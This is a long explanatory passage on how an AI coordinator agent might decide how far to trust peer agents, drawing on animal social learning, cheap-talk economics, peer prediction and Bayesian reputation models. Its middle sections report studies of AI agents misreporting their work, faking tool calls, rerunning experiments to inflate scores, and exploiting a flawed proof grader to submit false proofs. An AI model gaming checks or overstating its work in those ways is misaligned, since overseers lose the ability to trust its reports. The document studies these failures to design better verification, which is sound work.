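Learners who cannot see success often use cues that tend to accompany it, such as status. In *Processing of novel food reveals payoff and rank-biased social learning*, Canteloup, Cera and colleagues (2021) gave unshelled peanuts to two groups of wild vervet monkeys, which used three techniques to open them. In the group that opened nearly all the peanuts, biting the shell from the side worked in 47 per cent of attempts, and the other two techniques each worked in less than 10 per cent. The monkeys tended to learn the technique with the best visible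 payoff, but they also favoured the techniques of high-ranking individuals.

High-ranking monkeys opened more peanuts than others, but they also handled more, so they may have had better access to food rather than greater skill. The first monkey in that group to open a peanut was a low-ranking male who had recently arrived, and a learner that chose whom to copy by rank alone would have ignored him. In this case, favoring high-ranking monkeys did little harm because the monkeys could also see which technique worked.

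Rank in monkeys is only a rough equivalent of human prestige, which people give to those they respect. Prestige indicates reliability when people award it for skill at the task in question and have seen the results. It misleads when it spreads to other subjects, as when people trust Fijian yam growers' advice on medicinal plants. Signs of expertise can also mislead. According to Heyes, people in Western societies who know little about mathematics or science put more trust in science that comes with equations. An equation is easy to add to a report, so an AI agent should not treat one as a sign of quality unless the agent can follow the argument.

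A second cue is confidence. Heyes notes that two people working together can do better if they tell each other how sure they are and give more weight to the surer one. This works if both are well calibrated, meaning that when they say they are 90 per cent sure, they are right about 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment Heyes describes, people were less confident in their wrong decisions than in their right ones. But people differ in how readily they express confidence, so the person who sounds surer may not be more likely to be right.

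In 2007, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie reported experiments in which mock jurors found confident witnesses more credible than hesitant ones. When a mistake came to light, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about that part of the testimony. The less confident witness could then seem more credible. The jurors seemed to be judging how well each witness's confidence matched the facts.

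Listeners can correct their trust in this way only if they discover the mistake. A peer agent that is always certain about unverifiable claims may never lose credibility, so its confidence continues to persuade others even though it doesn't indicate whether the claims are true. An agent could see whether the peer is also always certain about claims the agent can check and, if so, give less weight to the peer's confidence elsewhere.

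Copying the majority is a third substitute. The majority is a good guide to reliability when its members are usually right and have judged separately, but it misleads when they have copied one another or share the same mistake. Kendal, Coolen and Laland describe experiments in which researchers trained small groups of guppies to take a long route to food although a shorter one was available, then replaced the trained fish one at a time with untrained ones. Three days after the last trained fish had left, the groups still often took the long route. They were also slower to switch to the short route than fish on their own, probably because a guppy that leaves its group is more exposed to predators. By then, the group's agreement showed only what earlier fish had learned.

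Animals can give better evidence more weight than the size of a group. In another experiment that Kendal, Coolen and Laland describe, sticklebacks saw six fish at one feeder and two at the other, but the two fish were getting food more often. The observers preferred the feeder with two fish. However, Canteloup and colleagues cite a different experiment in which sticklebacks followed the majority to the less rewarding feeder. Coolen, Ward and colleagues point out in *Foraging nine-spined sticklebacks prefer to rely on public information* that theory predicts more blind copying when learners can see others' decisions but not the information behind them. Agents that share conclusions but not evidence are in that position.

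Past accuracy is the cue closest to reliability. Vale and colleagues cite evidence that children copy accurate people in preference to inaccurate ones, and research by Koenig, Harris and others shows how children can do this even when they cannot check the answer themselves. A preschool child watches two people name familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly, for example by calling a ball a shoe. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen. Children tend to accept the name given by the person who was right before.

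In 2007, Pasquini, Corriveau, Koenig and Harris varied how often each of two people was right. Four-year-olds trusted the more accurate person in every comparison, including when one was right 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the two had made no mistakes. The older children therefore seemed to compare how often each person was wrong, as reliability-weighted copying requires, while the younger ones may have distrusted anyone who made a single error.

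An AI agent could copy this method by asking a peer questions to which it already knows the answers. The method works to the extent that the peer's accuracy on these questions predicts its accuracy on questions the agent can't answer, which is more likely if the two sets are similar in subject and difficulty. An adult who calls a ball a shoe is probably a poor guide to unfamiliar tools, but one who names the ball correctly may still know nothing about tools. Similarly, a peer's success in finding an obvious flaw in code is little evidence that it would find a subtle one.

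### Where do these strategies come from?

Researchers disagree about what makes animals and people follow these strategies. Kendal, Coolen and Laland treat them as rules of thumb that evolved through natural selection. Part of their evidence is that nine-spined sticklebacks, after watching others feed, usually went to the richer of two feeders, while three-spined sticklebacks went to either feeder equally often. Nine-spined sticklebacks have weaker defences against predators, so exploring in open water is more dangerous for them and they have more to gain from watching others.

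Heyes argues that most copying strategies are simpler than they look. Animals can behave as if they had a rule about copying when they are only associating events with rewards. In one experiment, bats learned to fly to a certain sound for food. Food then also became available at a second sound, where some of the bats saw a trained companion feeding. Those bats switched to the second sound if the first now led to food only half the time, but not if it still led to food every time.

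This looks like "copy when dissatisfied", but Heyes argues that the bats chose the second sound because irregular rewards had made the first less attractive. When the researchers played only the second sound, both groups of bats with companions were equally likely to approach it, which suggests that dissatisfaction had not made them keener to copy.

Heyes makes an exception for some human strategies, in which people think explicitly about who knows what. People using these strategies are more like cooks, who know the rules they follow and can state them. In one experiment, for example, the more participants believed that an adviser wanted to help them, the more they relied on the advice, unless they had learned that the adviser did not know which option it favoured. People learn such rules from one another, so the rules can draw on many people's experience. Heyes thinks young children's choices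 of whom to copy can mostly be explained without this explicit thinking.

In *Learning Together, Better, Faster*, Barfuss, Tittel and Mann (2026) show that reward learning alone can produce quite elaborate strategies. In their model, the world is in one of two states, and an agent earns a reward if its action matches the state and a penalty if it doesn't. Each agent gets a strong or weak signal about the state, and the signal may be wrong. One agent acts first, and the second sees that action before choosing its own. The agents start with no rule about copying and gradually learn to repeat whatever earns more.

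When both states are equally likely, the second agent learns to copy the first if its own signal is weak, and otherwise to trust its own signal. At one noise level in the model, for example, a weak signal is right about 61 per cent of the time and a strong one about 82 per cent. The first agent follows its signal, weak or strong, and is right 69 per cent of the time. Its action is therefore better evidence than a weak signal but worse than a strong one. By copying only when its own signal is weak, the second agent raises its accuracy from 69 to 74 per cent.

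When one state is more likely than the other, the agents learn subtler rules, such as copying only if a weak signal points to the less likely state. In the conditions Barfuss and colleagues tested, agents that could learn from each other earned up to 14 per cent more than agents learning alone. The simulation shows that animals would not need a dedicated rule for copying, though they may still have one. The result fits much of Heyes's account, which also explains most animal strategies by general reward learning.

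Each explanation suggests a different way to build an AI agent. If good strategies are rules of thumb suited to particular surroundings, a designer can program them into the agent, such as a rule to consult a peer whenever its own answers conflict. Such rules are predictable and take little computation, but the two stickleback species show that a rule can suit one animal and not its close relative, so the designer would have to revise the rules as the agent's tasks and peers changed.

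If the best human strategies are explicit, the designer can give the agent both the rule and the reason for it. Heyes thinks people learn the rule "follow the majority only if its members could see the results" from others, and a single learner might take a long time to discover it. An explicit rule is also easier for people to inspect and correct. Heyes suggests, as a question for research, that explicit strategies may be especially valuable when payoffs are invisible and copying is costly. The coordinator with the payment update is in a situation much like this.

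If copying strategies are learned from reward, designers can let agents discover them through training. Barfuss and colleagues found that agents with an accurate internal model of their environment learned about twice as fast in pairs as alone, while agents without one learned more slowly in pairs. But every agent in the simulation received its reward after each round. Agents that handle unverifiable claims would have to train on cases where the truth is already known, such as old software whose flaws have since been found, and this training would help only if their peers made similar mistakes on new software.

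## What changes when a peer reports success instead of showing it?

The capuchins that copied the canine technique had seen it open a fruit, and a monkey cannot fake that result. If they had only received a message that canines work best, they would have needed some reason to believe it. An agent that receives only a peer's report of success also needs a reason to believe it.

### Why believe a message that costs nothing to send?

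Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it is free, the receiver cannot check it, and it does not commit the sender to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that cheap talk can still be informative, and that it can reveal more when the sender's and receiver's interests match more closely.

Suppose a peer knows how ready an update is on a scale from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The coordinator wants to release the update to a matching share of customers, so 40 per cent if readiness is 40. The peer always wants the share to be 10 points higher. If the coordinator took exact figures at face value, the peer would add 10 to each, so the coordinator cannot believe them.

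The coordinator can believe a vaguer report. If the peer says only whether readiness is below or above 30, the coordinator does best to release to 15 or 65 per cent of customers, the middle of each range. At a readiness of exactly 30, the peer would like 40 per cent, which is equally far from both. The release it wants rises with readiness, so it has no reason to lie about which side of 30 readiness is on.

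A peer that wanted 2 points more could credibly distinguish five ranges: 0 to 4, 4 to 16, 16 to 36, 36 to 64 and 64 to 100. The ranges widen towards the top, so the most favourable reports are the least precise. If the peer wanted 25 points more, the coordinator could learn nothing from its reports.

A yes-or-no claim leaves less room for compromise. A peer that gains from approval whether or not the code is sound will write "no fault found" either way, so that report has a likelihood ratio of one. If the peer reports a flaw anyway, the coordinator can believe it. A peer that loses as much as the coordinator from a bad release has no reason to mislead it. This fits the simulated market for expert services, where telling sellers to care about fairness nearly eliminated fraud in single encounters. But the model assumes that senders don't mind lying. Cai and Wang found in 2006 that people in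 such games told the truth more often than the model predicts, and an AI agent may do the same if its training has made it honest.

Sperber and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), focus more on the listener. They argue that people have mental mechanisms for judging whether a source is competent and well-meaning, and whether a message fits what they already know. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain so much from lying that listening would soon stop being worthwhile. Vigilance makes lying risky, so on this account reports stay informative even if most claims go unchecked, as long as listeners catch some falsehoods and the speakers are worse off for being caught.

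Michaelian argued in 2013 that people are too bad at spotting lies for their vigilance to keep speakers honest, so speakers must be fairly honest for other reasons. A 2006 review by Bond and DePaulo found that people without special aids correctly tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

AI models do little better when they judge one another's work. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) asked five models to read simulated customer-service conversations and say whether the agent had completed the task. No judge scored above 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, even when given the full task requirements. The judges tended to believe agents that ended with a confident message. A simple program that learned from word patterns scored 0.83. However, rewriting honest admissions in a confident style changed both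 the program's and the judges' verdicts in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases. Vigilance based on tone would therefore be easy to evade.

Henrich (2009) suggested that learners look for credibility-enhancing displays, which are actions a speaker would be unlikely to take without believing their own claim. Eating a mushroom after calling it safe is such a display, because a sincere speaker expects little harm from eating it and a liar expects a lot. On this view, a report is informative when the speaker backs it with this kind of action. The action shows only that the speaker believes the claim, though, and a forager who is sincere but mistaken can still be poisoned.

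An AI agent can't eat a food to show that it is safe, but it can sometimes act on its own claim, for example by building its own software on a library it calls safe. The company that runs the agent could also agree to pay for any flaw the agent's search missed. A log of the search is good evidence only if it comes from a system that the agent cannot alter, because an agent that can write a report can often write a false log too. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents. The investigation found clear evidence of faked tool calls, which are the recorded steps in which an agent uses a program or opens a file, in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

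### Four ways for a report to mislead

How a coordinator should respond to a false report depends on why it was false. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, distinguish a source's expertise, its capacity to provide accurate information, from its trustworthiness, its intention to do so. The two vary independently. A carpenter who knows wood well may still recommend the wrong kind to sell surplus stock. Two further cases fall between a lack of expertise and outright dishonesty, one in which a report overstates the work and one in which it omits part of it.

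| Problem | Example from the payment update | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The peer searched all the code and missed the flaw | A more skilled peer, or a different method of searching |
| Overstatement | The peer searched half the code and reported on all of it | An independent record of the files it opened |
| Selective reporting | The peer ran five scanning tools and mentioned the four that found nothing | A full list of the tools it ran |
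| Deceit | The peer found the flaw and hid it | A check outside its control, or a change in what it gains |

A peer may overstate its work through carelessness or on purpose, and in practice the two can overlap. The distinction matters if an agent tests a peer with questions whose answers the agent already knows. Such a test can measure expertise, but a deceitful peer could answer every question correctly and lie only about claims that the agent cannot check.

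### How often are AI agents' reports false?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, reports a test of whether AI agents can do original research. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a way of training AI models. The test compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

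Both write-ups implied more success than this. When the agents struggled to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by chance. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both agents also described their methods in detail, though the methods helped little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they built on. In the transcripts, both recognised that rerunning would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye could not tell whether the agents were cheating on purpose, confused or incoherent.

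This is mostly selective reporting, and Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue. Selective reporting can still mislead a reader a good deal. Suppose a useless method produces scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten runs will score about 3 points above the average, so an agent that reports only that run will seem to have found an improvement, even though the score is genuine.

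Results from two agents on one task cannot show how common the problem is. A larger study by Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories assessed 135 research papers written by nine AI agents. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review.

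The best evidence on simpler claims about work done comes from Smyth and colleagues. They gave 12 models five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked them to report what they had reviewed. The files were short enough for every model to take in at once. They then compared each report with a record of what the agent had opened, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

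Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs. In 53 per cent of these incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27 per cent it did not disclose the gap. Reports were misleading in about 80 per cent of incomplete runs overall, and this share ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete work.

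In such a setting, a claim of completeness is weak evidence that the work is complete. Agents read every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. Even if all 366 complete reviews came with a claim of completeness, that claim would be true only 47 per cent of the time, and its likelihood ratio would be at most 1.9. An admission of incomplete work is more believable, because an agent that wants to seem successful has no reason to invent one.

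Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that had opened every file missed 32 per cent of them, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent, and agents that admitted gaps missed 77 per cent. An honest report therefore does not mean the work was thorough, but the coordinator can use it to see which parts still need checking.

The tasks were deliberately demanding, partly because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards agents for seeming to have finished. On an easy task, finishing and seeming to have finished amount to the same thing. As a task gets longer, doing the work takes more effort, while claiming to have done it still takes little. OpenAI has trained models to admit failure by giving them impossible tasks and rewarding an honest answer. Yet its GPT-5.6 models, released after OpenAI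 introduced this training, gave misleading reports in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews.

Completion claims were far more reliable in Advani's 9,876 customer-service simulations, mainly because the agents seldom failed. They completed 8,146 of the tasks, and 616 of the 1,730 failures ended with a false claim of success. If every successful agent said it had finished, about 93 per cent of the clear completion claims were true.

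When agents failed, they falsely claimed success less often where somebody else could see the result. They did so in 45 per cent of failures in airline tasks and 47 per cent in retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the state of the device, the figure was 3 per cent. Vigilance theory would predict this difference, but there was only one such setting, and it also differed from the others in other ways. In a separate set of app tasks, older models claimed success in 76 per cent of 1,879 failed runs, though that figure covers only two agent designs and excludes runs that ended without a verdict.

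An agent may also vouch for something it does not know first-hand. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, quoted by Smyth and colleagues, the model can pass on claims from its helper agents without verifying them. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) gave several simulated users an agent each and made the agents share resources. Some agents made unsupported claims about other people.

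Honest error is harder to count, because it leaves no mismatch between the report and the work. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but not whether the theorem states what its author meant. *AI4SLT* (2026), an account of a library of statistical theory written in Lean, describes three wrongly stated theorems that survived several rounds of an AI agent's own review. The agent kept failing to complete the proofs and tried ever more drastic rewrites. Only a human discovered, by constructing counterexamples, that the statements themselves were false.

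None of these studies measures how often peers deceive on purpose. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and most of the false reports they found could come from carelessness or from a habit learned in training. The cause makes little difference to how much a coordinator should count a single report now, but it matters more over time, because a deceitful peer can adapt to whatever checks the coordinator introduces.

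### When visible success is false too

An agent that distrusts reports and copies only what it can see succeeding can still go wrong, as a 2026 experiment by Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean. The agents could send each other messages, post on a public board and study a shared library, which automatically received every proof that the grading program accepted. Their instructions forbade cheating, but only the grader enforced this.

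In the first hour, the agents solved 37 of the conjectures. One agent then found a flaw in the grader that let through solutions proving nothing. Within half an hour, the grader had accepted false proofs of the other 34. Agents that searched the library for good techniques found the false proofs, worked out how they had passed, and recorded the method in their own notes.

Nine per cent of the agents exploited the flaw without hesitation, and another 5 per cent did so after first refusing. One of the agents that first refused had watched others submit false proofs without consequences, and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. The scoring added pressure because each conjecture went permanently to the first agent to submit an accepted solution, which left honest agents with fewer and fewer problems to solve.

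The agents that copied the false proofs were using payoff-biased copying, and it worked by the measure they could see. The library filtered what others could copy, as the demonstrators did in the computer tournament, but it filtered by whether the grader accepted a proof, which was no longer the same as whether the proof was right. Testing before copying, as critical social learners do, would not have helped an agent that used the same grader as its test, because the false proofs would have passed again.

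Agents that used a different test did better. One read the proofs in the library and warned its peers that they contained no mathematics. Another confirmed the flaw on its own file, declined to use it, and posted a warning. Overall, 24 per cent of the agents resisted in some way, while 62 per cent never noticed anything. The library and message board that spread the cheating also let agents discover it, so isolating the agents would have removed this safeguard. These percentages come from a case study of one model under strong competitive pressure. Other groups of agents may behave differently, although the cheating did recur in independent runs.

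A better grader would have stopped this particular method. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) describes a system called Trellis, in which a separate supervisor program checks every proof in an environment that the agents cannot reach, so an agent cannot pass off an incomplete proof as complete. This check does not show whether the agent proved the right theorem. In early experiments, one badly chosen definition often undermined all the results that depended on it. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind researchers doubt that fixing graders will be enough, because agents looking for flaws are fast and persistent. They recommend treating the library as a shared resource, with rules that its users help make and penalties that increase with repeat offences.

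### Building up trust in order to spend it

A coordinator that trusts neither reports nor visible success can still consult a peer's record. But a peer that knows about the record can manipulate it. Suppose a peer makes 50 correct reports on small matters and then a false one about the payment update. Its reports are still 98 per cent correct, so a coordinator that counts them all equally will go on trusting it.

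A coordinator that gives more weight to recent reports can also be fooled. Under the learning rule from the previous section, which corrects an estimate by a fifth of each error, its trust in this peer would fall from nearly 100 per cent to about 80 per cent after the false report. Five more correct reports on small matters would bring it back above 93 per cent, and the peer could then lie again. The coordinator could instead keep a separate record for important claims, but those are rarer and often harder to verify, so the record would grow slowly.

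A peer with a bad record can also return under a new name. Friedman and Resnick modeled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), where people meet at random online and can change names whenever they like. If everybody trusts newcomers, cheats can keep cheating and changing names. The community can prevent this by distrusting newcomers until they have proved themselves, but this also hurts honest newcomers. Friedman and Resnick found that some loss of this kind is unavoidable as long as people can change names freely.

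Suppose a trusted agent earns 2 points more per task than a distrusted one, and each newcomer has to complete ten tasks before others trust it. An agent that starts again under a new name then loses 20 points, so a lie that gains it 30 still leaves it 10 ahead. Doubling the trial period to 20 tasks would deter that lie, but every honest newcomer would also lose 40 points instead of 20. Friedman and Resnick considered charging an entry fee, which might exclude people who cannot afford it. They also proposed that a trusted authority give each person a single name that they cannot replace, without revealing who they are.

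New names are even easier to get for AI agents, because a company can start another copy of an agent in seconds. Attaching the record to the company would make a bad record harder to escape. A company can also replace the base model behind an agent and keep the name, in which case the coordinator would be trusting a new agent based on the old one's record.

### Paying peers to predict one another

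Even if nobody can check a report against the truth, it may still be possible to reward honesty by comparing the report with another peer's. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed a way to do this, called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. The method uses each report to forecast what another peer will say, and rewards the first peer according to how accurate that forecast is. It doesn't reward agreement alone, because that would encourage a peer with an unusual finding to hide it.

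For example, two peers might search the payment code, with the same invented rates as before (a fifth of updates are flawed, and each peer finds three quarters of flaws and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of sound updates). If their errors are independent and the first peer finds no fault, it should expect a 91 per cent chance that the second finds none either. If the first finds a fault, that chance falls to 40 per cent.

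The coordinator turns the first peer's report into one of these forecasts, F. It then pays the peer

100 × (1 − (X − F)²)

where X is 1 if the second peer reports no fault and 0 if it reports one. This formula is a proper scoring rule, which means that a peer expects to earn most when the forecast matches what it really believes. If the second peer is honest, a first peer that has found a flaw expects 76 points for reporting it and 50 for hiding it. If it has found nothing, it expects 92 points for saying so and 66 for inventing a flaw. Honesty is the best choice for each peer as long as the other is honest, so it is an equilibrium, and neither the coordinator nor the peers have to learn whether the code is sound.

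The method also has to make searching worthwhile. In this example, a peer that searches and reports honestly earns about 89 points on average, while one that writes "no fault found" without searching earns about 84. The coordinator would have to scale up the rewards until the 5-point difference was worth eight hours of work. It would also need to know the rates behind the forecasts, and the peers would have to agree with those rates.

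Honest reporting is also only one of the possible equilibria. If both peers always write "no fault found", each receives 99 points, which is more than they would get for honest work, and neither gains by changing its report alone. In 2014, Gao, Mao, Chen and Adams tested peer prediction in an online experiment and found that participants settled on uninformative reports, whereas most told the truth when their payments did not depend on one another's answers.

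Later designs address part of this problem. Dasgupta and Ghosh's 2013 design pays two peers for agreeing on the same task, but subtracts an amount based on how often their reports on different tasks agree. Peers that always say "no fault found" then earn nothing. The design needs many similar tasks, and it still rewards two peers for making the same mistake on the same task, which agents that share a base model may do without planning to cheat. Any such payment can also influence an AI agent only through its training, its instructions or the company that collects the money.

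## How much should a report count when the reporter's record is known?

Payments can make honesty worthwhile, but most reports come without them. A coordinator can still work out how far to believe a peer if it knows how some of that peer's earlier reports turned out. (The next section deals with peers whose reports nobody ever checks.)

Suppose a peer has been moving a customer database to a new server. Such moves usually run late, so the coordinator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that this one is complete. The peer then reports "done". Engineers have checked 20 of its past reports on similar jobs, and 18 were correct.

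### From a record to a changed belief

The calculation is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 30 per cent chance gives odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. Bayes' rule then says

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the posterior odds are the odds after the report. Young and de‐Wit (2025), in *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model*, use the same rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then the amount a report adds to belief, and it is zero for a report that carries no information.

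To find the likelihood ratio, the coordinator has to estimate the peer's reliability. The raw score is 18 out of 20, or 0.90, but raw scores are misleading when records are short. A peer with one correct report out of one would seem infallible. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a better estimate for rating traders online. It uses a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible reliability between 0 and 1 is, given the record. Two numbers, α and β, fix its shape. If both are 1, the curve is flat (a "uniform prior"), so every reliability is equally plausible. Each correct report then adds 1 to α and each wrong one adds 1 to β. After r correct and s wrong reports, the average of the curve is

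estimated reliability = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In Jøsang and Ismail's example, seven good results and one bad one give an estimated reliability of 0.8. A single correct report gives only 0.67. The peer with the database has an estimated reliability of 19/22, or 0.86.

If the peer is equally reliable whether or not a job is complete, it says "done" for 86 per cent of complete jobs and 14 per cent of incomplete ones. The likelihood ratio is 19/3, or 6.3, and multiplying it by the prior odds of 0.43 gives posterior odds of 2.7. The coordinator should therefore be about 73 per cent confident that the move is complete. This is lower than the peer's reliability because the coordinator initially thought the move was probably incomplete. The two figures would match only if the coordinator had started at 50 per cent.

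After twenty reports, the coordinator is still quite unsure how reliable the peer is. The beta distribution gives a 95 per cent chance that the peer's reliability lies between about 0.70 and 0.97. If the coordinator knew the true figure was 0.70, its belief should rise only to 50 per cent, whereas at 0.97 it should rise to 93 per cent. The coordinator can use the average for a single decision, but the width of the range matters when it is deciding whether to run more checks, which a later section discusses.

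The starting values matter most for newcomers. With a uniform prior, a peer without a record has an estimated reliability of 0.5, so its reports don't change the coordinator's belief. The same method works with other starting values, as *A Survey on Trust Modeling from a Bayesian Perspective* (2018) sets out. If similar peers are usually right about 80 per cent of the time, the coordinator might start with α = 8 and β = 2. A newcomer's "done" would then raise the coordinator's belief from 30 to 63 per cent.

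### Why one accuracy score is not enough

A second peer says "done" for 95 per cent of complete jobs but also for 40 per cent of incomplete ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.40, or about 2.4, so its "done" raises the coordinator's belief from 30 to only about 50 per cent. Its "not done" is much more informative, because it gives that report for 60 per cent of incomplete jobs and only 5 per cent of complete ones. A "not done" would lower the belief from 30 to about 3 per cent.

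This peer's accuracy depends on the jobs it gets. It is right 71 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of jobs are complete, but 92 per cent of the time if 90 per cent are. A coordinator that knew only the 92 per cent score would rank this peer above the first one. If it also assumed that the peer was equally likely to be wrong whether or not a job was complete, a report of "done" would raise its belief that the job was complete to 82 per cent instead of 50.

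The first peer's record could have the same problem. Suppose 16 of its 20 jobs were complete and it said "done" for all of them, but also for two of the four incomplete jobs. It was still right 18 times. If the coordinator makes a separate beta estimate for each kind of job, it estimates that the peer says "done" for 17/18 of complete jobs and 3/6 of incomplete ones. The likelihood ratio drops from 6.3 to 1.9, and the coordinator's belief that the job is complete rises to 45 per cent instead of 73. The estimate for incomplete jobs is very rough because it comes from only four cases, which the overall score doesn't show.

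The peer's "done" was true 16 times out of 18, or 89 per cent. That figure applies to new jobs only if they are as likely to be complete as the old ones, of which 80 per cent were. Before the peer reported, the estimated chance that the database move was complete was 30 per cent, so the 89 per cent figure does not apply to it.

### Adding the agent's own information

Suppose the coordinator also runs its own quick test, which gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time whether or not the move is complete, and the result is "not complete". The test's likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. If the first peer is equally likely to err in either direction, its report has a likelihood ratio of 6.3. Multiplying the prior odds by the two ratios gives 0.43 × 6.3 × 0.43 = 1.2, so the coordinator should be about 54 per cent confident that the move is complete. If the test result had been "complete",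 it should be 86 per cent confident. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the test's mistakes are unrelated to the peer's.

For numerical estimates, reliability corresponds to precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of a source's errors. The best combination weights each estimate by its precision, provided the errors are independent and neither source tends to be too high or too low. For example, the coordinator expects the move to take 100 minutes, and its errors have a standard deviation of 20 minutes. The peer expects 130 minutes, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10. The peer's precision is four times as high, so its estimate gets four fifths of the weight, and the combined estimate is 124 minutes. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of about 9 minutes, which is lower than either source's.

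In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) explains the gain from averaging by dividing each estimate into the truth, a constant bias and a random error. Averaging partly cancels the random errors but doesn't remove a bias that the sources share. A known bias is easy to correct. If the peer's estimates are usually 15 minutes too short, the coordinator can add 15 minutes to each before combining them with its own.

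### Old records and other tasks

The record so far counts every past report equally, which is a mistake if the peer has changed, for example because its owner has replaced the base model. Jøsang and Ismail give older results less weight by multiplying the earlier counts by a number between 0 and 1 each time a new result arrives. The rule from an earlier section, which corrects trust by a fifth of each error, works similarly, with each result counting four fifths as much as the one after it.

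ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009), in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*, show how much it can matter to give older outcomes less weight. When all outcomes count equally, five successes give an estimated probability of success of 0.86, and a failure afterwards lowers this to 0.75. If each new outcome halves the earlier counts, the five successes give 0.75 and the failure lowers the estimate to just under 0.5.

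Fading also limits how much a coordinator can trust a peer. With a factor of 0.9, the weights of past results (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) never add up to more than 10, so the estimate for a peer that has never been wrong can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92, however long its record. If the peer hasn't changed, fading discards good evidence. ElSalamouny and colleagues cite a proposal to set the factor to 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of results over which the peer stays the same, but the proposal includes no method for finding m.

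They compare fading with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a peer switches between unobservable states. In their example, one state produces mostly successes and rarely ends, while the other produces failures 95 per cent of the time. How well fading approximates such a peer depends heavily on how stable its states are. Changes in an AI agent may be easier to follow. If the coordinator knows when a peer got its new base model, it can reduce the weight of all earlier results in one step and count new results in full.

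A similar adjustment can help when the record comes from a different task. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the reliability of language model agents as highly task-dependent. One solution is to keep separate records. TRAVOS, a reputation system described in *Explaining reputation assessments* (2020), makes a beta estimate for each aspect of a peer's performance and calculates a confidence level for each. It also adds other agents' ratings of the peer, giving less weight to raters that seem inaccurate.

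Keeping a separate record for each task leaves fewer reports in each record, so a coordinator may want to use reports from related tasks too. Suppose the first peer's 20 reports were about software tests rather than databases, and the coordinator counts each as a quarter of a report. The record shrinks to 4.5 correct and 0.5 wrong, the estimated reliability falls to 5.5/7, or 0.79, and a report of "done" raises the coordinator's belief to 61 per cent instead of 73. The quarter is invented for this example. A sensible fraction would come from data on how well agents' records in one task predict their results in the other, and it should be zero if the records have no predictive value.

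As the previous section described, a peer can gain trust on small jobs and then exploit it on a large one, even within one kind of task. Jøsang and Ismail describe a case in which three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings from honest sales and from rating each other favourably. The beta system can give more weight to the results of valuable transactions, but this helps only after a large one has gone wrong.

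### Lack of skill, dishonesty and bias

Two peers with the same score may be wrong for different reasons, and those reasons can affect how the coordinator should interpret each peer's next report. Young and de‐Wit contrast their model of biased sources with earlier models in which sources differ in expertise and honesty.

| Source | Says "done" if the job is complete | Says "done" if it is incomplete | What "done" tells the coordinator |
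|---|---|---|---|
| Honest expert | Always | Never | The job is complete |
| Source with no expertise | Half the time | Half the time | Nothing |
| Expert who always lies | Never | Always | The job is incomplete |
| Source fully biased towards "done" | Always | Always | Nothing |

A listener who knows that a source consistently lies can still learn from it by reversing its reports. Reversal doesn't help with a fully biased source, which gives the same answer whatever the facts. A biased source may still sincerely believe its claims, because its information or reasoning is one-sided.

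Real sources are mixtures. The second peer's error rates fit the model exactly if it says "done" regardless of the facts 35 per cent of the time and otherwise gives an impartial report, which has about an 85 per cent chance of being expert and a 15 per cent chance of being a coin toss. With these probabilities, it says "done" for 95 per cent of complete jobs and 40 per cent of incomplete ones.

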